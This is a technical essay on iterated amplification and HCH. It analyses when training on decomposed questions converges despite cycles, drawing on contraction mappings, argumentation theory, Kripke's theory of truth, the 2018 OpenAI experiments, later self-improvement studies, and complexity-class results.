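The budget turns "100 + 100 with budget 3" and "100 + 100 with budget 1" into different questions. Every arrow now leads to a smaller budget, so the graph has no cycles, every rank is finite, and training converges to the same answers from any start. But while the budget restores the proof's premise of finite rank, it breaks the premise of local correctness. A question with a budget of 1 has rank 0, so H has to answer it correctly alone, and H can't. The error then spreads all the way up the graph.

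As the comment points out, a larger budget doesn't help if H keeps decomposing the question in the same way. With a budget of 1,001, the guess comes from the 1,001st human. If the budget is even, the last human gets the question "What is 2 × 100?" If H knew the answer to that, the answer at the top would be 200 for every even budget and 150 for every odd one, so it would never approach a limit. A budget does no harm when it is at least as large as the decomposition needs. For example, counting eight coins by halving takes a budget of 4, which lets every chain reach a single coin before the budget runs out.

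### Cycles that converge anyway

In the transit example, ridership and train frequency depended on each other in a circle. Suppose a thousand passengers a day will use the line in any case, and each hourly train attracts another five hundred. The operator, for its part, will run one train an hour in any case and one more for every two thousand passengers. Write V(a) for ridership in thousands and V(b) for trains per hour. Then

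$$V(a) = 1 + 0.5\,V(b), \qquad V(b) = 1 + 0.5\,V(a).$$

H answers each question by asking M the other one and doing this calculation. If $M_0$ answers 10 to both, the answers in successive rounds are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25. They approach 2, which is the only solution of the two equations. The error begins at 8 and halves in every round. The answers also converge to 2 if $M_0$ answers a million to both questions, or gives a different number for each.

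The cycle is harmless because H's sum shrinks whatever error is in M's reply. Measure the distance d between two models by the largest difference between their answers to any single question. Amp is a contraction if there is some number λ below 1 such that, for any two models M and M′,

$$d(\mathrm{Amp}(M), \mathrm{Amp}(M')) \le \lambda \, d(M, M').$$

This condition rules out two different fixed points, because the distance between them would have to be at most λ times itself. The contraction principle, a standard theorem of analysis, guarantees that exactly one fixed point exists and that repeating the update converges to it from any starting point. If local correctness also holds, the truth is a fixed point, so training converges to the truth. The answers about ridership and frequency therefore converge to the truth even though they depend on each other, as long as H has the two equations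 right.

The speed of convergence depends on λ. Reducing the error from 8 to 0.001 takes 13 rounds when λ is 0.5 and 895 rounds when λ is 0.99.

Small changes to H's rule make a big difference. In the table, H answers each of the two questions by asking M the other one and applying a rule to the reply, x. H uses the same rule for both questions. The dependency graph is the same in every row.

| H's rule | Fixed points | Both answers, starting from 10 |
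|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.5x | 2 for both questions | 6, 4, 3, 2.5, approaching 2 |
| x | any number, the same for both questions | 10, 10, 10 |
| 1 + x | none | 11, 12, 13, growing for ever |
| 1 − x | any two numbers that add up to 1 | −9, 10, −9, alternating for ever |
| 1 + 2x | −1 for both questions | 21, 43, 87, growing for ever |

The last row has exactly one fixed point, but training moves away from it unless it starts there, so a unique fixed point is not enough for convergence.

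Researchers on weighted argumentation have worked through much the same mathematics. In their models, each argument starts with a numerical weight, other arguments raise or lower it, and a program repeats the update until the numbers settle. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, uses the contraction principle to guarantee convergence for some graphs with cycles. Graphs without cycles need no such condition. Potyka proves by induction that they always settle, after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) has a linear rule of the same form as the transit equations, in which an argument's strength is its own weight w plus the combined strength of its neighbours divided by a constant δ. The rule converges if every argument has fewer than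 δ neighbours acting on it, and the limit is

$$\left(I - \tfrac{1}{\delta}G\right)^{-1} w,$$

where I is the identity matrix and G is the matrix of who acts on whom. For ridership and frequency, δ is 2, each question has one neighbour, both weights are 1, and the formula gives 2 for each.

Contraction has a drawback, which Potyka calls a loss of open-mindedness. The stronger the guarantee, the less the final strengths can differ from the initial weights. Similarly, an H whose answers barely depend on M's is safe from circular errors but gets little help from M. If H's rule is 1 + 0.1x, training converges very fast, but to 1.11, which is hardly more than the 1 that H would give if M's answer were zero. With 1 + 0.9x, training converges slowly, to 10.

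Contraction is also of little use for questions with a few discrete answers, such as yes or no. The distance between two such answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. A contraction would have to bring any two models closer than 1, which means to 0, so H's answers could not depend on M's.

Convergence does not require contraction either. When H counts coins by halving, an error of 9 in each reply becomes an error of 18 in the sum, so λ is 2. This is why the wrong answers for the full list doubled from round to round. The answers still became correct eventually, because there was no cycle to carry the errors back to earlier questions. For this reason, work on weighted argumentation still commonly assumes that there are no cycles. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) considers only acyclic graphs, because the strengths may fail to converge on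 cyclic ones.

### Whether many routes to the truth would help

Shah himself suggested that circular errors might not matter much in practice. There are usually a great many ways to argue for a true claim, and it would be extraordinary if all of them failed in a way that led M to the same wrong answer. He wasn't sure, and both he and Hubinger said that they would like to see experiments. (One of the 2018 experiments, on finding shortest paths, does involve cycles.)

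Comparing several routes to an answer can be useful, but a route helps only if it ends in something that H can answer correctly without M. Suppose H answers "What is 100 + 100?" by asking M for 2 × 100, 4 × 50 and 250 − 50, and taking the majority. If H answers each of those by asking for 100 + 100, M can return 150 for all four questions, and the three routes will agree on a false answer. The routes look independent to H, but the same model answers all of them, and each leads back to the original question.

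The process can converge to the truth even if H only rarely answers without going round the circle. Suppose that H answers each of 100 + 100 and 2 × 100 by asking M the other question nine times out of ten, and one time in ten counts out the sum properly and gets 200. $M_0$ says 150 to both. If M learns to reproduce the distribution of H's answers, both H and M say 150 in the first round 90% of the time. In the second round, H says 150 only when it asks M and M says 150, which happens 81% of the time. After 44 rounds, M says 150 less than 1% of the time. H's occasional counting makes the process a contraction with λ = 0.9.

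But if M learns only H's most common answer, M's answer never changes. H answers 150 nine times in ten, so M learns 150 and gives it back to H in the next round. Majority voting has the same defect. If two of H's three routes are circular and the third ends in counting, the false answer wins two to one in every round.

It would help if H could recognise the sound route. The commenter who suggested adding the last number in a list to the sum of the others thought that H often could. H should find that direct calculation more convincing than a subtraction that starts from a longer list. H might also know that a half-trained M is more reliable on shorter lists. Correct answers would then spread from short lists to long ones, much as they do without cycles. The commenter admitted that this is less natural outside computation, where it may not be obvious which case is simpler, and Shah replied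 that this was his main worry.

So the suggestion is plausible for arithmetic, where H can tell a calculation from a rewording. It seems much weaker for a question like which transit design is better, because many of the routes may depend on the same few judgments about how people will behave, and H cannot reliably tell which routes end in a fact.

### Arguments that attack each other

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) proves a theorem about yes-or-no questions that closely resembles the convergence proof. Dung considered a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and asked which ones a reasonable person could accept together. One of his answers is a complete extension, which is a set of arguments that do not attack each other. The set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members, and it includes every argument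 it can defend in this way.

Dung calls a framework well-founded if it contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is attacked by the next. This rules out both cycles and endless chains, as finite rank does. He proved that a well-founded framework has exactly one complete extension. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose we accept the arguments that nothing attacks, reject whatever they attack, and continue in this way as far as possible. If some argument is still undecided, one of its attackers must be undecided too, and so must one of that attacker's attackers, and so on without end, which a well-founded framework doesn't allow.

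We can turn this into amplification by making each question "Is this argument acceptable?" H asks M the same question about every attacker, and answers yes if M's answers are all no. The question is a base question when the argument has no attackers. Caminada's *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (2008) gives an example without a cycle. The first argument is that Ralph will go fishing because it is Sunday. The second, which attacks the first, is that he will visit his parents instead because it is Mother's Day. The third, which attacks the second, is that his parents are away because it is a leap year. Nothing attacks the leap-year argument, so H accepts it in the first round. H then rejects the visit in the second round and accepts the fishing in the third, whatever $M_0$'s answers were.

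A cycle of two arguments has several possible outcomes. Suppose one argument is that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each argument attacks the other, and there are three complete extensions: one with only the Quaker argument, one with only the Republican argument, and the empty set, which corresponds to taking no position. If M has to answer yes or no, there are two fixed points, and at each one M accepts exactly one argument. If M starts by accepting both arguments and learns the two answers together, it will alternate between rejecting both and accepting both from one round to the next.

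A cycle of three has no yes-or-no solution. In Caminada's version, Bert says that Ernie is unreliable, Ernie says the same of Elmo, and Elmo says the same of Bert. If we believe Bert, we can't rely on Ernie. Nothing then counts against Elmo, who says Bert is unreliable, so we can't rely on Bert. If we disbelieve Bert, the same reasoning leads us to believe him. The only complete extension is the empty set. A model that starts by accepting only Bert's statement goes through six different combinations of answers and then returns to the first. This is the same problem as the contrary H, spread over three questions, because three reversals in a circle amount to one.

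Graded answers can restore a fixed point here, as random answers did for the contrary H. *Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) describes a family of rules that give each argument a value based on its attackers' values. In an isolated cycle with an odd number of arguments, all of them get the same value. For instance, if an argument's value is 1 minus half its attacker's, then Bert, Ernie and Elmo each get 2/3. This rule is a contraction, so training would converge to that value, but equal values give us little basis for deciding which of the three to believe.

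Dung held that a properly posed problem can have no solution. He gives the example of three people who each love the next one in a circle. No marriage between two of them is stable, because one partner would always prefer the third person, who would prefer them in return. A model that kept changing its answer about who should marry whom would be reflecting a real feature of the situation.

Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, draws a similar line for sentences about truth. He calls a sentence grounded if working out whether it is true eventually leads to sentences that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white". "This sentence is true" and "This sentence is false" are both ungrounded. Kripke builds up an interpretation of the word "true" in stages, each using the results of the one before, until nothing changes. At this smallest fixed point, only the grounded sentences have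 truth values. In other fixed points, "This sentence is true" can be either true or false, much like the shared answer to 100 + 100 and 2 × 100. Grounded sentences have the same value in every fixed point, while "This sentence is false" has no value in any. Sentences can also be ungrounded without a cycle, as in an endless list where each sentence says that the next is true. Kripke starts with no assumptions about which sentences are true, so circular sentences stay undecided, whereas amplification starts from a random model and so gives answers to circular questions anyway.

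A cycle doesn't always make a sentence ungrounded. Suppose Dean says everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean, so each statement is about the other. If Dean has also said another true thing about Watergate, Nixon's statement is false whether or not Dean's is true. We can then judge Dean's statement from Nixon's other statements about Watergate.

Dung's paper opens with a similar quarrel. Two people from countries at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first says that the second's government doesn't recognise his, and the second replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, as in the Nixon case. The first speaker then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it, and no argument attacks this one. The framework still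 contains a cycle, but its only complete extension consists of the first speaker's two arguments. Under amplification, from any starting model, H accepts the unattacked argument in the first round, rejects the second speaker's argument in the second and accepts the opening argument in the third. If H asks about the unattacked argument first and stops as soon as M says yes, the convergence proof covers this case, because the error-free runs contain no cycle. If H always asks about every attacker, the proof no longer applies, but the answers are the same. With finitely many questions, the absence of cycles is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a unique outcome. When there is a cycle, the outcome depends on what H does with the replies.

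## The 2018 experiments, with and without cycles

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing problems. In three, H's subquestions form no cycles. In a fourth, finding the shortest path through a network, H answers one kind of question by asking M the same question. M learned that task too.

### The five tasks

Every question comes with a context, which is a list of facts such as the edges of a network. M reads the whole list. H never sees it and can only look up one fact at a time, but the lookups are always right. At full size, the tasks are:

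- **Permutation powering.** A permutation σ sends each of 64 elements to one of the 64. M has to say where x ends up after k steps, for k from 2 to 63.
- **Sequential assignments.** The context defines 64 variables, either directly, as in x := 3, or from two others, as in x := f(y, z). M has to find the value of one variable.
- **Wildcard search.** A function f gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. M has to add up f over all the strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit.
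- **Shortest path.** A network has 64 vertices and 128 one-way edges. M has to find the distance from x to y.
- **Union find.** A network consists of separate trees, each with one labelled vertex. M has to give the label of the tree that contains x.

H was a hard-coded program, and a second model that predicted H's decisions (the predictor) did most of H's work. Like H, the predictor never saw the whole context. M began with problems of size 8, and the size increased by one whenever M predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly, up to a maximum of 64. Those training answers came from the amplified predictor, so the decision to increase the size used no true answers. At any time, half of the problems were of the current size and most of the rest were smaller, so M could keep correcting its mistakes on small problems.

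The copy of M that answered subquestions was the running average described earlier. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the target network in Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from its own estimates. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the model that supplies those estimates, so the training targets don't jump with every update.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on true answers. M ended up about as accurate under amplification, with "at worst a modest slowdown". Each question also took about twice as much computation, because producing one training answer required running M and the predictor between three and ten times. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of this work, describes the goal as matching ordinary training with less information, not outperforming it.

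Amplification used far less information than ordinary training, taking between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H instead of tens of millions of true answers. Only the predictor, which had an easier task, learned from so few examples. M still trained on an enormous number of answers, which the predictor and the older copy of M produced together. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, since predicting a person might take a high-quality language model.

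### Thirteen steps of a permutation

In permutation powering, H halves the number of steps. Suppose M has to find $\sigma^{13}(x)$. Thirteen is twice six plus one, so H asks M where x is after six steps, asks where that element is after another six, and looks up one more step:

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^6(\sigma^6(x))).$$

Six steps are three steps taken twice, and three steps are few enough for H to look up without M.

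For example, take eight elements, numbered 1 to 8, and let σ add 3, going back to 1 after 8. Starting from 1, six steps lead to 3, another six lead from 3 to 5, and one last step leads to 8. If M wrongly answers that the first six steps lead to 4, H will next ask about six steps from 4 instead of from 3, but the question is still about six steps. Whatever M answers, the number of steps at least halves each time, so no chain of questions can return to its first question.

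The rank of a question therefore depends only on k. It is 0 for two or three steps, 1 for four to seven, 2 for eight to fifteen, 3 for sixteen to thirty-one and 4 for thirty-two to sixty-three. With exact copying, M would answer every question correctly after five rounds.

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on this task separately for each of these depths, and the curves rise in the order the proof predicts. The amplified predictor's accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approaches 100%, since the predictor needs no help from M on these. M's accuracy on them rises next, then the amplified predictor's accuracy at the next depth, and so on. M's accuracy on powers from 32 to 63 rises last.

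However, M never copied the amplified predictor exactly, and was less accurate than it at every depth. The amplified predictor was slightly less accurate than M was one depth lower, because its answer depends on two correct replies from M. If M is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, both replies are right about 96% of the time. Accuracy also dropped whenever the problems got bigger, which gives the curves a sawtooth shape. Unlike in the proof, answers that had become correct did not always stay correct. M still learned the task, which suggests that the induction can tolerate a fair amount of imperfect copying, at least over only five levels.

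The other two tasks without cycles work in much the same way. In wildcard search, H replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, asks M for the sum for each new pattern, and adds the two sums. Each new pattern has one fewer star. A pattern with one star has rank 0, because H can look up both values, and a pattern with six stars has rank 5.

In sequential assignments, H looks up how x is defined. If the definition is f(y, z), H asks M for the values of y and z and looks up f for that pair. The definitions can't form a cycle, because eight of the 64 variables get plain values and each of the others refers to two variables that come before it. A chain could have as many as 56 links, but the two variables are chosen at random, so chains are usually much shorter.

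### How H finds a shortest path

The shortest-path task uses two kinds of question. H answers the first kind, "What is the distance from x to y?", like this:

1. Look up whether there is an edge from x to y. If there is, answer 1.
2. Ask M for the first vertex on the path from x to y. Call the reply z.
3. Look up whether there is an edge from x to z. If there isn't, answer "?", which means that M's replies were no use.
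4. Ask M for the distance from z to y.
5. Add 1 and give that as the answer.

If M replies correctly, z is one step closer to y than x is. So if this were all, the rank of a question would be limited by the distance. But M also has to learn the second kind of question, "What is the first vertex on the path from x to y?", which H answers like this:

1. Ask M for the first vertex on the path from x to y. Call the reply z.
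2. Choose at random between asking M the same question again and looking up a random neighbour of x, meaning a vertex that x has an edge to. Call the result w.
3. Look up whether z and w are neighbours of x.
4. If neither is, answer with a random neighbour of x.
5. If only one is, answer with that one.
6. If both are, ask M how far each of them is from y, and answer with the closer one.

(In the printed version of line 6, H asks how far each of them is from z. But z is one of the two candidates, so the sense seems to need y.)

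Line 1 puts an arrow from the question to itself, as does the H who only repeats M's reply. Longer cycles can also arise when H compares two neighbours of x by asking for their distances to y. Finding each distance requires asking for the first vertex on that neighbour's path to y, and the path may lead back through x. Such questions have no finite rank, even when all of M's replies are correct, so the convergence proof doesn't cover them.

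Line 6 also behaves oddly when y is a neighbour of x. Christiano and colleagues count the distance from a vertex to itself as the length of the shortest round trip, not as zero, so H may judge another neighbour to be closer to y than y itself is. This doesn't affect the distances, because for neighbours H answers 1 immediately and never asks for a first vertex.

### Why the cycle does no lasting harm

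H's lookups limit what M can get wrong. If M's answer is a vertex that isn't next to x, H discards it and answers with a neighbour of x instead. After one round of exact copying, M's answer is always a neighbour of x, though it may be the wrong one.

If M's distances are good enough, H can then use them to tell good neighbours from bad ones. A false distance tends not to last, because H adds 1 for every edge and stops counting only at a real edge into y.

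Suppose that A has edges to B and C, B has an edge to Y, and C has only an edge back to A. The shortest path from A to Y goes through B, but $M_0$ recommends going from A to C and from C to A, and puts both at distance 0 from Y. H calculates the distance from A by adding 1 to M's distance from C, and the distance from C by adding 1 to M's distance from A. Both answers are 1 after the first round, 2 after the second and 3 after the third, and they keep growing for as long as M sends A to C. This is the rule 1 + x, which has no fixed point on a circle of two questions. The growth is useful here because the distance from B has been 1 since the first round, when H looked up the edge to Y. From the third round on, H will therefore judge B to be closer than C whenever it compares them.

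H still has to come across B. When M always answers C, z is C, and w is B only if H chooses a random neighbour (probability 1/2) and that neighbour is B (also 1/2). So H answers B a quarter of the time. If M learns to do the same, H is more likely to see B in the next round, because either of its two requests to M may now produce it. Assuming that H always prefers B when it sees it, the share of correct answers in successive rounds is 25%, 53%, 77%, 92% and 98%. After that, the distance from A settles at 2 and the distance from C at 3.

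If M gave only H's most common answer, it would output C forever. The scheme depends on M sometimes outputting a rare improvement, so that H can compare it with the usual answer and keep it.

In a larger network, correct answers spread outwards from y. H knows by lookup which vertices are one edge away. Once M has learned these distances, and any false distances have grown larger than them, H can recognise the right first step from vertices two edges away, and then three. This is the same order as in the proof, with distance in place of rank, but the number of rounds is no longer fixed because H has to wait for the right neighbour to appear.

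So H uses the question it asks itself through M to remember the best first step found so far. This H checks M's reply against an edge, and about half the time against a fresh alternative, before passing it on, whereas the other H only repeats the reply. The process isn't a contraction, because adding 1 to a distance doesn't change the size of its error.

Policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning, works in a similar way. It measures how well the current policy, a rule for choosing actions, does from each position, switches to any action that looks better by this measure, and repeats. In the path task, M's first vertices are the policy and its distances are the measure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023) describes the improving step as a function that takes any policy and returns a better one, judged by a given reward function.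 Applying this function repeatedly leads to the best policy.

This differs from policy iteration in two ways. Policy iteration usually compares all the available actions, while H compares at most two. Policy iteration also measures the current policy properly before changing it, while M learns distances and first steps at the same time, so H may compare neighbours using distances that belong to an older policy. The comparison also shows that this works only because shorter paths are better and H can confirm every edge. In the transit designs, H would have nothing like the edges to confirm unless H could check some of M's claims about passengers directly.

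The cycle isn't a necessary feature of shortest paths. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the task with a simpler recursion, in which the shortest distance from s to t is the smallest value of

$$\text{min-dist}(s, x) + \text{dist}(x, t)$$

over all vertices x with an edge to t. This too is circular if the network has a loop, since t may lie on the way to x. But H could instead ask for the shortest path with at most n edges, and answer by asking about each neighbour with at most n − 1. Every arrow would then lead to a smaller n. In a network of 64 vertices, no shortest path needs more than 64 edges, so this depth budget would be large enough, at the price of up to 64 times as many questions and an H who can list all of a vertex's neighbours.

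### Union find and the number of calls

Christiano and colleagues give the full decomposition only for shortest path and write that the one for union find "involves similar ideas". In the shortened version, H asks M for a vertex on the path from x to a labelled vertex, then for the label of the tree containing that vertex. M also has to learn how far each vertex is from a label, and H can look up random neighbours. H therefore probably improves M's suggestions by comparing distances, as in shortest path, which would make union find circular too.

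| Task | What H asks M | Cycles | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assignments | the values of two earlier variables | no | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | two questions about half as many steps | no | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | two sums with one star fewer | no | 10,000 |
| Union find | a vertex nearer the label, then its label | probably | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | the same question again, and distances | yes | 24,000 |

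The two tasks at the bottom took two to four times as many calls as the others. The calls train the predictor, which has longer procedures to learn and more kinds of question to handle in these tasks, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to cycles.

### What the experiments leave open

The people who wrote H knew how to solve all five problems, which OpenAI describes as tasks with direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know". H's steps were correct by design and its lookups never failed, so two of the premises, local correctness and a way down to base questions, were largely built in. The experiments mainly tested the third premise, exact copying, and found that M could succeed with less than exact copying. Christiano and colleagues write that their results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions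 people would produce.

They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of coming up. With real questions, whoever designs the system would have to do this without a list of the subquestions.

Evans and colleagues point out that each task had its own fresh model and broke down into smaller problems of the same kind. The transit question instead breaks down into questions about money, passengers and landscape, which one model would have to learn together. They also give an example where amplification would fail for a simpler reason. A small, simple neural network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single step even from true answers, so it can't learn to do so from its own. The model could learn all five tasks in the 2018 experiments from true answers.

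The shortest-path result is encouraging but weak evidence about cycles. M learned a task with a circular decomposition about as well as it would have from true answers. But Christiano and colleagues report no run in which H skipped the edge lookups or the random neighbours, so the explanation above for why the cycle did no harm is still an untested argument. They also did not design the experiment to answer the questions about cycles that were discussed on the forum two years later.

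### Later versions of the loop

In mid-2019, Evans and colleagues knew of no other paper that had implemented the method. Christiano later released the code, and Richard Möhn's *Usable implementation of IDA available* announced a version that other people could run. Möhn used it for a small experiment, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, in which he deliberately made H fail some of the time. M became more reliable than the amplified predictor that trained it. This reverses the gap in the 2018 curves, but it makes sense if the failures are random, because M's best guess is then the answer H usually gives. Möhn warned that such a small experiment offers few insights and that his own mistakes had spoiled some of the other results.

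Later researchers used similar loops on language models, mostly without mentioning amplification. Zhang and Parkes taught a model to add. A script first gave it correct examples with up to six digits, including examples of a single step that adds the last digits and leaves a problem one digit shorter. From seven digits on, the model trained only on its own answers. It shortened each sum by one to five digits, guessed the result after every step and took a majority vote. For each sum a + b, it also solved b + a separately and discarded the sum if the two answers differed. The trained model could directly add numbers of up to 29 digits with at least 98% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 52% at 32 digits and to zero from 35 digits on. Training had stopped because errors built up despite the checks.

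This is amplification with the model in H's place, and the graph is a single chain with one link per digit. So the model can keep answering correctly for more than twenty levels without being given any new true answers, if filters remove most of the errors.

The most recent and most thorough extension is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2018 paper as a precedent for its method. The researchers give a model a hard problem already split into parts, combine its answers to the parts by a fixed rule, and train it to solve the whole problem directly. In one task, the model finds its way through a grid of connected rooms, starting with single rooms and adding one room per round, up to 13. A model that was 99.4% accurate on single rooms at the start ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9% ended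 at 19.4%.

They also tried a rule that is sometimes wrong. To add long numbers, the model adds two blocks of digits separately and the rule writes the results side by side. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 33 and 105, so the rule produces 33105 instead of 3405. This breaks local correctness, since the rule combines two correct sums into a wrong answer. When such sums stayed in the training data, the model got better at first and then worse. When a filter removed them, the model kept improving and could even do sums with a carry between the blocks, which it had never trained on in that form.

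Filtering worked less well in another task, where the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule took the longer of the longest runs in the two halves, which is wrong when a longer run crosses the middle. Filtering removed those strings, so the model had no examples of them to learn from, and its accuracy fell almost to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in the halves.

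Shin and colleagues prove a simple bound that ties these results to the premises. Let ε be the share of training problems in which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share in which the rule would fail even if every part were right. The share of wrong training answers, ρ, then satisfies

$$\rho \le \varepsilon + \xi.$$

Exact copying and local correctness would make both terms zero. The bound applies to one round at a time and does not cover cycles. These tasks have no cycles, because every problem breaks down into shorter ones.

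*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports that models can reach much harder arithmetic, maze and string problems without decomposition, by repeatedly training on their own direct answers to slightly harder problems. This required a careful schedule and filtering answers by length and majority vote. Shin and colleagues tried direct answers under their own schedules and saw little or no improvement on addition and the rooms, so the advantage of decomposition may depend on how well the alternative is set up.

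They also trained models from Qwen3.5, a family of pretrained language models. A model with 2 billion parameters learned to write chains of up to four shell commands by joining its answers for the single commands. After three rounds, it was right on 88% of chains of two to six commands, but on only 46% of chains made entirely of commands it had practised alone and never in a chain. Models of three sizes also improved on questions in ordinary English, such as when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, by answering one step at a time and training on the result. In the first round, only 45% of these composed answers were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest, but training on them helped much more than training on direct answers to the same questions.

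Other recent work has an outside standard to train against, and amplification is hard without one. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), language models invent subtasks and hand them to copies of themselves. Nobody knows the right answers to the subtasks, but the final outcome can be checked. Shin and colleagues had no such check in their self-training loop, but they didn't ask the model to invent subtasks. For the questions in English, the steps came from annotations in the dataset.

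## Whether hard questions can be decomposed without cycles

In the comments under *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger wrote that "it should be possible (at least in theory)" for H to avoid cycles on any computable claim. Shah agreed but replied that H "isn't going to be able to do this in practice". He compared Hubinger's claim to saying that H could in theory write down a reward that captures everything H wants.

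### One machine step at a time

A question is computable if some Turing machine answers it and then stops. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head over one of them. In each step, the symbol under the head and the machine's current state determine what the head writes, the machine's next state, and whether the head moves one cell left or right.

A machine can add 1 to a binary number by starting its head on the rightmost digit. If the head reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and the machine stops. Given 011 (three), the machine takes three steps to produce 100 (four).

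| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1, head |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1, head | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0, head | 0 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 1, stopped | 0 | 0 |

The head moves at most one cell per step. So what is in a cell depends only on what was in that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, if we count the head and the machine's state as part of the cell the head is on. H can therefore answer any question about the table by asking three questions about the row above:

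1. To find cell 1 after step 3, H asks about cells 0, 1 and 2 after step 2 and hears "blank", "0, head" and "0". The head is reading a 0, so H answers "1, stopped".
2. To find cell 1 after step 2, H asks about the same cells after step 1 and hears "blank", "0" and "1, head". The head will write 0 in cell 2 and move left, so H answers "0, head".
3. To find cell 2 after step 1, H asks about cells 1, 2 and 3 at the start and hears "0", "1" and "1, head". H answers "1, head".
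4. To find any cell at the start, H reads the input.

Every subquestion is about an earlier step, so no chain of questions can return to its starting question. A bad reply from M may make H's answer wrong, but it can't change which three questions H asks. A question's rank is its step number, and with exact copying M gets the top question right in round four.

The argument also holds for complex machines. H does need to know how long the machine could run, to know which step to ask about at the end. If H doesn't know this, H can instead describe the whole tape and ask M what will happen from there, as in Hubinger's first proof. This can't create a cycle if the machine halts, because a machine that returned to exactly the same tape, state and head position would repeat itself forever.

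So Hubinger's claim is correct, at least for an H who can handle step numbers and tapes of any length.

### How many questions it takes

If different people answered every question in the example separately, the question about step 3 would lead to 3 questions about step 2, 9 about step 1 and 27 about the start, 40 in all. Most of these are duplicates. The 27 questions about the start concern only seven different cells, and there are 16 different questions altogether. For a question about step t, the two totals are

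$$\frac{3^{t+1}-1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad (t+1)^2.$$

At 20 steps, HCH answers 5.2 billion questions, because it is a tree of separate people who don't share answers. Amplification needs only 441, because M reuses what it has learned and gives the same answer whenever a question recurs.

Sharing is not enough for very long runs. A run of $2^{100}$ steps still gives rise to about $10^{60}$ different questions.

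Sometimes H can lower the rank by halving the number of steps, as in the permutation task from the 2018 experiments. To find out what the tape looks like after $2^{100}$ steps, H asks what it looks like after $2^{99}$ steps, then asks what that tape turns into after another $2^{99}$. The rank is now 100, so the answer arrives after 101 rounds. But this only works if the whole tape fits into one answer, and there are still more than $2^{100}$ different questions. M could not store each answer separately, so it would have to find a pattern.

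### What Hubinger's two posts prove

Hubinger's posts compare training methods by the complexity class they can reach, meaning the set of problems a machine can solve with a given amount of time or memory. He assumes that H can do anything computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Consulting M takes H only the time to write the question and read the reply. A method reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some strategy that makes an optimal M answer correctly.

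| Method | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating H alone | P | a machine can solve them in polynomial time |
| Weak HCH, first proof | PSPACE | a machine can solve them with a polynomial amount of tape, however long it takes |
| Weak HCH, second proof | EXP | a machine can solve them in exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps for a question of length n |
| Strong HCH | R | a machine that always stops can solve them |

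In weak HCH, questions and answers are ordinary text that H has to read in full. In strong HCH, they can also contain pointers to other texts of any length. H can then store the tape as a chain of linked cells and read only the cells near the head, so it doesn't matter how long the tape gets.

The PSPACE result in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and the EXP result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* concern the same system. Hubinger says that his results are lower bounds, so the PSPACE result is still correct but weaker than the EXP result.

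The EXP proof has a small mistake. Hubinger numbers the cells by their distance from the head, so H never has to ask where the head is. H asks three questions about the previous step to find the state and the symbol under the head, and two to find the symbol in any other cell. But for the cell that the head has just left, the printed rule returns the symbol from before the head wrote over it. On the adding machine, this rule would leave 111 on the tape, which gives seven as the sum of three and one. The repair is easy, because H already knows the state and the old symbol and can work out what the head wrote. The proof also starts with a blank tape, but H should read the starting symbols from the input. With these two changes, the argument works.

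Weak HCH can't solve problems outside EXP if its questions don't depend on each other in a cycle. Only exponentially many texts are short enough for H to read, so an ordinary computer could list every possible question and answer them in order from the lowest rank up, in exponential time.

The difference between EXP and R comes from a cap on how much one person can read, which has to be set by the length of the original question. If each person could instead take time in proportion to the length of the question they received, the tape could get one cell longer at every level of the tree, and weak HCH would reach R as well.

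If every chain of subquestions has at most polynomial length, a computer can work through the tree one branch at a time in polynomial memory, storing only the current chain. Every problem solved this way is therefore in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP contains problems that PSPACE doesn't, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems that weak HCH can solve have no acyclic decomposition with chains of polynomial length, however clever H is.

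### Having an answer and having a program

The proofs let H's strategy depend on the problem. In each of them, H already knows the rules of a machine that solves it.

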